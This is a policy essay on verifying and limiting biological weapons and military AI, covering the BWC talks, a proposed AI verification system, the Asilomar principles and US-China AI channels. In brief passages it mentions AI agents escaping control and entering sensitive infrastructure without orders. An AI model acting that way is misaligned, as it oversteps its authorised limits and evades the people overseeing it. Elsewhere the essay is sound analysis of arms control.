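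Inspections would not begin soon even if states adopted every proposal in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The draft proposes another working group, on compliance and verification, to consider mandatory declarations, site visits, rapid investigations of alleged violations and possibly a new international agency. That group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The draft also proposes a mechanism for scientific advice, another for international cooperation, and a permanent staff of seven for a treaty with nearly 190 members.

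The members did not finish by the end of 2025, as planned, and Russia blocked the agenda at their annual meeting that December. In February 2026 they argued about which parts of the convention a verification system should cover. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted wider coverage, and some wanted to include Article X, under which members promise to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. If Article X were included, a country that refused to export a fermenter might be accused of non-compliance.

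Some governments think only a legally binding system can work, while others would combine binding and voluntary measures. Voluntary visits could start sooner, but a country with something to hide would decline them.

The next session, from 17 to 21 August 2026, started badly. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates refused in public to approve some passages they had already accepted in private. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, reminded them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody." He then split the hardest questions among small groups.

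The small groups made more progress. Members approved a section on confidence-building measures after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time to study it. They also used language from the convention's prohibitions to reach agreement on nearly all the remaining points about what future verification talks should cover. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* also reports progress on the scientific mechanism.

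By the end of the session, delegates had accepted 93.5 percent of the text, up from about 60 percent at the start of February. The figure overstates how close they were to a deal, because the remaining text contained the hardest questions. All the agreement was also provisional, so no member has to stand by the parts it accepted unless the members adopt the whole report.

Several of the remaining disputes had little to do with inspections.

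| Dispute | Positions |
|---|---|
| Export controls | Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell biological equipment, and exporters want to keep the final say |
| Money for cooperation | The United States objected to contributions from outside the membership, such as the European Union's |
| Annual meetings | Some countries want them to take decisions, and others want to leave decisions to the five-yearly review conferences |
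| Consensus | Some want every new body to work by consensus, and others fear that this gives each member a veto |

These questions delay verification because the members are negotiating a package, as governments have tried to do in the Middle East. Poorer countries want help with biotechnology in return for accepting more oversight. Delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the cooperation and science mechanisms mirror each other. Because the members decide by consensus, one unresolved dispute can block the whole package. If five independent disputes remained and each had a 90 percent chance of being settled in time, the chance of settling all five would be 59 percent.

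According to CBW Events, the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft, and Iran and Russia were the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. That account seems incomplete, since the list of disputes also includes several points on which the United States held out in August.

The last five working days run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's official notice, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. The annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and should set the dates for the 2027 review conference. No outcome was available on 5 December. Bencini warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum would work better, and CBW Events suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons, so it could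 support investigations of alleged attacks, but it would do little to help find a secret programme before an attack.

### Detecting cheats without exposing secrets

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a general explanation for such failures in their 2023 article *Dual Use Deception*. They point out that nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, yet states have managed to control some of them. In their theory, the prospects for control depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on integration, meaning how far the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy.

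If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating. A close look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread. Either problem may be manageable alone, but together they can leave governments with no inspection system they would accept, because any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

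An example with invented numbers shows how the two problems multiply. An agreement is worth 10 to a government. Checking a recognisable weapon takes 2 units of access, and checking a technology whose uses look alike takes 8. Each unit of access reveals secrets worth 1 if the technology is confined to a few military sites, and 3 if it is everywhere.

| | Confined to a few sites | Spread through the economy |
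|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Costs 2 | Costs 6 |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Costs 8 | Costs 24 |

Only in the last case do the lost secrets cost more than the agreement is worth.

Long-range nuclear missiles belong in the top left of the table. They resemble space rockets, but a silo field is easy to tell apart from a spaceport, and an inspector at a missile base learns little about the rest of the economy.

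Some precision weapons are easier to inspect than others. A cruise missile is plainly a weapon, although its nuclear and conventional versions may look the same from outside. Armed forces use such missiles widely, so inspections could expose ordinary war plans. Even so, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. A total ban was easier to check than a limit on the nuclear versions would have been, since any such missile was a violation. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Small drones are much harder to check. Ukraine apparently used a hobbyist autopilot to attack Russia's bombers, and no inspector could have identified that autopilot as a strategic weapon.

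AI would be hard to inspect under an arms control treaty. The same language model can help a company with its accounts and an army with its target lists, as Claude's role in Maven showed. An inspector who examined the model closely enough to see everything it could do might learn how to copy it. The large data centres that train such models are easier to find than the software itself, but an inspector could not tell what the chips were working on just by seeing them.

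Most biology is in the bottom right too, but not all of it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the smallpox virus, and both accept regular visits from the World Health Organization. The visits check safety and would not reveal a secret stock elsewhere, but they show that governments can tolerate inspectors when the dangerous material is confined to a few known rooms. Filling bombs with a pathogen would also be easier to recognise than studying it. Cross and Carus write that special units, training exercises and written doctrine may reveal a large military programme, whereas research looks almost the same as civilian science.

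The chemical convention is a difficult case for the theory because the chemical industry is huge and spread throughout the economy. The convention's inspections are acceptable partly because the most dangerous chemicals are easy to recognise, and partly because instruments can hide results that are irrelevant to the treaty. The covers on warheads under New START similarly hid details that inspectors did not need. A technology's place in the table can therefore improve if engineers find a way for inspectors to check compliance without learning much else.

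Nobody has found a comparable method for biology in general. An instrument might confirm that a sample contains no known strain of anthrax without revealing the sample's other genetic data. But finding anthrax would not prove a violation, because the general purpose criterion permits work with it for peaceful purposes. A negative result would also be little evidence that the sample contained no new pathogen.

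The theory explains why the BWC lacks inspections better than it explains why the treaty exists. Cross and Carus would answer that states gave up biological weapons easily because they saw little use for them. If so, governments may have accepted an unverified ban in 1972 because cheating did not seem very dangerous. If biological weapons became more useful, members would want better inspections but would also have more secrets to protect.

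### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was surprising because the US government had resisted verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant". The White House published no plan to go with the speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog by a veteran observer of BWC meetings.

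A few more details came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The organisers' flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and investigate outbreaks, and that it could screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of the speech.

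The officials did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it flagged a laboratory. The Trench reports that they sidestepped a question about how to test such a system and keep people's confidence in it. CBW Events (2025) also notes that many aspects were unresolved, but takes the presence of such a senior official as a sign of serious political attention.

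There was little sign of a more detailed plan in the following months. SIPRI's *Preventing biological weapons proliferation* (2026) found in March that nobody had yet used AI tools to support reporting under the BWC. When the August session opened, almost a year after Trump's speech, the only government working paper submitted for it was Iran's, on banning attacks on medical and biological facilities.

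Fluegel thinks that critics have paid too much attention to the proposal's technical weaknesses and too little to the political opportunity. Trump likes American AI and making deals, so diplomats could offer his administration a chance to export AI tools that help poorer countries with medical research and treaty reports. This is a sensible way to keep the administration interested, and more complete reports would be useful. But a government that hides a weapons programme will leave it out of its report, even if it uses AI to prepare the report.

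*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and compare information. For example, it could read scientific papers, patents, purchase records and job advertisements in dozens of languages, and find that a supposed vaccine plant had never produced a vaccine. AI could do this for every suspicious site, while a human analyst could cover only a few.

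### False alarms when violations are rare

If an AI system searched every laboratory for weapons work, most of its alarms could be false even if it rarely made mistakes, because nearly all laboratories are innocent. If the world had 50,000 relevant laboratories and 50 of them did weapons work, a system that flagged 90 percent of the weapons laboratories and 1 percent of the rest would produce 45 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. A flagged laboratory would have only about an 8 percent chance of doing weapons work. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent laboratory in a thousand.

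False alarms are also a problem when judging whole countries. Cross and Carus count no more than ten states with biological weapons programmes at any one time. If ten of 190 countries had programmes, a system that caught 90 percent of violators and wrongly accused 5 percent of the other countries would identify nine guilty states and accuse nine innocent ones. If only two had programmes, it would identify about two and still accuse about nine innocent ones. When fewer states violate the treaty, a larger share of accusations is false.

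Other fields deal with this by following a quick first test with a more accurate one. If inspectors visited all 545 flagged laboratories, confirmed 80 percent of the guilty ones and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the innocent ones, they would have 36 correct findings and 25 mistaken ones. That is a far better basis for diplomacy than the original list. But 545 visits would take the OPCW more than two years at its pre-pandemic rate, and the BWC has no inspectors. AI screening would therefore increase the need for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

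The error rates in these examples are also optimistic, because developers would have very little data to train the system on. The roughly two dozen known biological weapons programmes were mostly small, secret and over before modern biology began. Cross and Carus note that outsiders know much about Taiwan's past nuclear weapons work but have no details of a biological programme it may have had in the same period. Developers cannot use a past case to train or test a system if analysts cannot say whether it was a real programme.

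A violator would also try to fool the system, perhaps by keeping every paper and purchase order from its weapons programme vague. The toxin researcher in Anthropic's cases did this with progress reports, whatever the reason. The system would then tend to miss careful violators while still flagging honest laboratories that publish openly about dangerous pathogens.

Many of those laboratories are American. The United States has a large biological defence programme, military funding for research on dangerous pathogens and a history of secret projects that resembled weapons work. A system that applied the same criteria to every country would probably flag some of its sites. The US government would then have to allow inspections or explain why it rejected the system's findings about American laboratories but accepted those about Russian ones.

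## Proposals to apply nuclear risk reduction tools to AI and biology

On 8 and 9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought together more than 100 people at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. They came from AI companies, American national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and research institutes, according to the Center's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). The Center chose Asilomar because biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new way of combining genes from different organisms.

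### What the Asilomar organisers concluded

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, complain that debate about AI has split between people who fear human extinction and people who fear a terrorist building a "bomb in a cave". They think most of the nuclear and biological risk lies between the two. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or convince leaders in a crisis that they have a brief advantage. They propose anticipatory arms control, which means agreeing on restraint before armed forces and companies come to depend on a technology.

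Existing forums are too slow to manage these risks. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, and negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft. AI companies usually notice a dangerous new capability first, but *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that weapons experts are needed to judge whether the capability creates a real security risk. The paper calls for a standing forum where developers and outside experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

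In June the organisers adopted seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Some are very general, such as the principle that AI must protect human survival. Under the more specific ones, developers should assess new capabilities before releasing them, and anyone who restricts access to dangerous technology should also try to reduce states' reasons for wanting it.

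The most demanding passage in the principles would allow new surveillance and nuclear command systems only if someone had shown that they reduce the risk of nuclear use. Read literally, it could block the American satellites for tracking moving vehicles that are due to launch from 2028. A satellite that can find missile launchers makes the launchers' owner less secure, although it may also help warn of an attack. The principles do not specify who would judge whether a system reduces the risk, and no military is likely to let an outsider decide.

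Several governments and leading AI companies have endorsed the need for an ongoing process, and the organisers plan a second conference in April 2027. Shaw and colleagues compare the process to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. Soviet scientists attended the first Pugwash meeting, so an equivalent today would need Chinese and Russian experts. They accept that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

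### A pledge not to use AI for biological weapons

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at CEPA, an American think tank, has described a pledge by the presidents of the United States, China and Russia not to conduct research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors. Writing in 2025, just after scientists had announced the first AI-designed viruses, Lewis thought it unlikely because China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI risks seriously and the Trump administration preferred to talk about business.

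The three presidents have since shown that they can agree on a statement about weapons. They held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a Russian state media report, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss nuclear risks. Sputnik's summary mentions neither biological weapons nor AI, but another such declaration could easily include a sentence on both.

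The pledge would add nothing to the law, because the BWC bans these weapons whatever tools a state uses to develop them. A badly worded pledge could do harm by implying that a weapon designed without AI was less objectionable. It would be safer for the presidents to reaffirm the whole ban and add that it applies whether or not a state uses AI.

The political benefit would depend on whether the other governments believed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* argued in September 2026 that the danger from AI and biological weapons may come more from perceptions than from actual capabilities. The precedent is discouraging, because Moscow was suspicious when Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, even though the renunciation was genuine.

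Lewis also considers a more precise agreement, based on performance thresholds. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, applies its strictest rules to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A biological version might restrict AI models that score above some level on laboratory tasks. Lewis thinks nobody understands AI well enough to choose a threshold that would last. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports similar doubts among experts, who said that testing lags behind the models and that hands-on laboratory skill is hard to measure. In the uplift trials of 2025, for example, AI helped novices a great deal on a computer and much less at a laboratory bench.

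### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

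The US and Chinese governments use different names for their talks on AI. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls them a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met.

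The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists biological weapons, hacking and AI agents that escape control among the risks that concern both the United States and China. The concern about biological weapons is with people who might misuse AI, which is an easier subject for the two countries than each other's military laboratories. Goldsmith's *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* proposes that they exchange intelligence about groups misusing freely available models and work on common standards for screening laboratory work on dangerous biological agents.

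Neither country would lose anything if the other stopped a terrorist, but an American warning about a suspicious DNA order would also reveal something to Chinese officials about how the United States had found the order. Former American officials quoted by Chow argue that AI safety talks help Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials believe that too, they have a reason to reveal as little as possible.

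Unofficial talks have produced more detailed proposals. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came from a dialogue that included retired generals, diplomats and scientists from China, Russia, the United States and other countries. Its 20 recommendations include screening DNA orders and regularly testing powerful AI models for safety. The paper also advises testers not to make a dangerous organism just to prove that a model's advice works, because this could cause an accident and would look suspicious to a rival. Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security endorsed the text, but no government has signed it.

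### Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons

In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons use. China did not sign (GZERO Media, 2024). Two months later, in Lima, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks.

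Xi and Biden could agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons partly because this required little of them, since neither government wanted software to start a nuclear war. Their statement doesn't address a more likely danger, that a president makes the decision based on an AI system's misreading of radar data. The Asilomar principles are meant to address this danger. Under them, officials should be able to examine the data and logic behind any AI advice on nuclear use, and to override it even when they have very little time.

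Neither side can check the other's compliance with the 2024 agreement, because an inspector who examined the software in a nuclear command system would learn how to attack it. The two governments could still tell each other about their procedures, such as how many people have to confirm a warning and whether they look at the original sensor readings. They could not prove their descriptions were true, but explaining the procedures might reveal a dangerous practice that one side had not thought about. Russia, which built Perimeter, was not part of the agreement.

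### Hotlines for outbreaks and laboratory accidents

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND researchers ran with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to build similar weapons. A biological hotline would matter in such a crisis because governments would urgently need to know whether the first release was an attack.

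INHR recommends that each government name an agency as its official technical contact for other governments on AI and biology, and that governments share information about threats. Designated contacts would provide one part of a hotline, but the recommendations do not include a crisis line for outbreaks or accidents.

The International Health Regulations already require a government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of concluding that an event, such as an outbreak, may be an international emergency. But these reports are meant to help doctors contain a disease, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. An agreement between rivals would send the information directly to their security officials.

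The convention on reporting nuclear accidents is a closer model. Governments adopted it after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and it requires early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across a border, including the time, place and nature of the release. A biological version could require the same for the escape of a dangerous organism.

The value of such a notice depends on how honest governments usually are. In the earlier example of an outbreak with signs of engineering, investigators gave an accident and an attack a 47 percent probability each. If governments admit accidents 60 percent of the time and falsely report attacks as accidents 10 percent of the time, a report of an accident would lower the probability of an attack to 14 percent. Silence would raise it to 64 percent.

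But if governments admit real accidents only 10 percent of the time, a report is no more likely after an accident than after an attack, so investigators can't use it to tell which happened. A hotline that a government first uses in a crisis would therefore be of little value. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the same point about AI incidents, urging Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine reports of small accidents would give each side a record to help it judge a frightening one.

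The Soviet Union would probably have lied about Sverdlovsk under any such agreement, because the truth would have exposed its weapons programme. Honesty would be easier if states had to report only the organism, place and date. Missile launch notices likewise leave out the purpose of the test.

The US-China channel for AI incidents has a similar problem of definition. The Straits Times quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer the call. It also cites researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders, which the victim could easily mistake for a deliberate attack. The channel could also carry news of laboratory accidents if someone who understood them were on duty at each end.

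### Sparing nuclear forces and command systems

Governments could also agree not to use conventional weapons against nuclear forces or the systems that control them. India and Pakistan signed a limited version in 1988, promising not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of those facilities every January. Acton and two colleagues have proposed keep-out zones in space to keep other satellites away from the high-altitude ones that warn of missile launches.

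Many states at war would refuse to promise to spare all nuclear forces. Ukraine could hardly agree to leave Russia's nuclear-capable bombers alone while they were firing missiles at its cities. Such a rule would also encourage governments to keep conventional weapons on nuclear bases, where the rule would protect them from attack.

A narrower promise might cover only early-warning satellites and the communication links that leaders use to order a nuclear strike. Losing these would be especially alarming. The agreement would need no inspectors, because a country would usually know quickly that it had lost a satellite. It would still have a military drawback, because the same satellites can help to defend against conventional missiles, as in Acton's scenario of a Russian attack on American satellites. The promise would be easier to keep if governments first separated their nuclear and conventional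 systems, but that is expensive.

A 1971 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to notify each other immediately if their warning systems show signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. China is not a party to the agreement.

Biological laboratories raise the same issue. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. Lewis treats the strike as a mistake. Accurate missiles make it tempting to act on such evidence, and hitting a laboratory that held dangerous pathogens might release them. Principle seven at Asilomar opposes the use of AI to enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities. However, a complete ban would also protect secret weapons laboratories, so governments that suspect their rivals of having one would probably insist on an exception.

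### RAND's nine measures

RAND (2026) published a strategy in August for preventing biological attacks that use AI. Three of its nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for instance by adding safeguards to open-source models and giving only approved users access to sensitive systems. A fourth expands the screening of customers and products, so that suppliers are less likely to sell an attacker the ingredients of a weapon. Two more aim to detect misuse by monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The last three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks.

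Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that the controls should extend to biological data. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, but universities publish theirs freely. Guerra would restrict the data most open to misuse to legitimate scientists. Guerra also said AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

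Access controls work best against people who have no alternative. If an attacker had to get past four barriers, and each stopped a lone individual 60 percent of the time, only 2.6 percent of individuals would get past all four. A state has its own virologists, can run its own AI models and can make or buy DNA through a respectable institute. If each barrier stopped a state programme only 5 percent of the time, 81 percent of such programmes would get past all four.

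Even the figure for individuals is too optimistic if one tool can overcome several barriers at once, as a capable open model without safeguards might. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a leading AI model. Someone with a better plan is still far from having a weapon, but the plan might include advice on avoiding the screening.

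For states, RAND relies more on raising an attacker's losses and the odds of getting caught. In the earlier example, an attacker expected to gain 20 from releasing a pathogen and lose only 10 through retaliation, so the attack seemed worthwhile. If better attribution raised the chance of identification from 20 to 30 percent, the expected loss would rise to 15, still less than the gain of 20. If vaccines and early detection alone cut the gain to 12, it would still exceed the expected loss of 10. With both improvements, the expected loss of 15 would exceed the gain of 12.

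This is a good argument for combining measures, as RAND recommends. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, also from August 2026, puts more weight on the second improvement, making a country so hard to harm that an attack achieves little. Better defences also work against natural epidemics and against attackers who do not care about punishment. However, they would have to be visibly good, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has warned that most biological defences are weak.

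RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone. An AI company or DNA supplier abroad could then sell what an American one refused to.

### Which tools transfer

| Nuclear tool | Precision weapons | Biology | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Partly. Large missiles and orbiting interceptors can be counted, but small drones cannot | Poorly. The BWC already sets the limit at zero, and there is no agreed unit for counting research | For missiles, a rule that counts nuclear and conventional warheads alike. For biology, a reliable measure of dangerous capability |
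| Verification | Partly, at missile bases and factories | Only at a few known sites, such as the two smallpox laboratories | A right of entry, and a way to check compliance without exposing other secrets |
| Notification | Yes for tests and exercises, no for wartime attacks | Yes for unusual outbreaks and accidents | A short standard form, and regular use in quiet times |
| Hotline | Yes, if the victim knows who fired | Yes for questions about an outbreak, though the victim may not know whom to call | An agreed definition of an incident, and experts on duty at both ends |
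| Pledge | Yes, for a short list of targets such as warning satellites | Yes, but it would mostly repeat the BWC | Clear wording, and some chance that others would notice a breach |

Notifications and hotlines transfer best to AI and biology because they let a government share information about an event without opening its laboratories. They can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but they don't stop a government that has decided to build a weapon. Limits and verification might, but they are the hardest tools to apply to biology.

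### Companies that hold the controls

During the Cold War, the governments that signed nuclear agreements also owned the weapons. In biology, an AI company decides whether its model answers a question about a virus, and a DNA supplier decides whether to fill an order. A treaty does not control either decision unless governments also pass domestic laws. The Belfer Center notes that safeguards on leading AI models are mostly voluntary and that DNA screening rules do not bind the whole private market.

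Even if nine of ten DNA suppliers screen every order perfectly, a patient buyer can still go to the tenth. INHR therefore recommends rules for makers and users of synthetic DNA, and for manufacturers of desktop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA.

The proposals differ on how much say companies should have. Herzog and colleagues want AI developers involved from the start, though they add that companies have often stopped short of restricting their own valuable products. Lewis would keep companies out of negotiations between states because, in his view, their presence turns talks into seminars. The two positions can be combined, since developers have to help decide what a safety test should measure, but only a government can promise not to build a weapon or threaten to punish an attack.

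Companies can also act faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. Anthropic banned the scientists' platform in its chikungunya case, although the operator was back within days. But a company cannot cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded. INHR suggests that governments consider limits on publishing the weights, the numbers that make a model work, for some biological models trained on large amounts of sensitive data. Those limits would have to be in place before a model's release and apply in every country with a capable developer.

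### Pledges without checks

The strongest evidence that unverified pledges reward cheating is the BWC, which the Soviet Union violated from the beginning. A dishonest government keeps what an honest one gives up, and how much this matters depends on what was given up.

Suppose a government gains 4 from a pledge if its rival complies and loses 1 if the rival cheats. Signing makes sense if the rival is more than 20 percent likely to comply. If the government would lose 12 instead of 1, that likelihood has to be above 75 percent, and few governments would be so confident without inspections.

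The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions is probably one of the less risky pledges to keep, even if a rival breaks it. A government that secretly let AI launch its missiles would risk an accidental war, and its rival would still have its own nuclear forces. Promising not to develop biological weapons with AI also carries fairly little risk for a country that does not want such weapons and can retaliate in other ways. The Soviet Union is not known to have used any advantage it gained by violating the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the United States had destroyed its own biological weapons.

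A pledge to stop defensive research on dangerous viruses would be much riskier. A country that kept the pledge might have no vaccine against a weapon that a cheater had continued to develop. A promise to stop hiding missile launchers or to leave them in their garrisons carries a similar risk, because a rival that had secretly kept its ability to strike the launchers could destroy them. Governments should not be asked to make such promises until someone can check that they are being kept.

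Even a pledge that is easy to make can do damage if officials start to rely on it. Western governments had little good intelligence on Soviet biology in the 1970s, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave them one more reason not to look. But the treaty also gave Vladimir Pasechnik's revelations in 1989 much of their force, because Britain and the United States could protest the broken promise as well as the weapons themselves.
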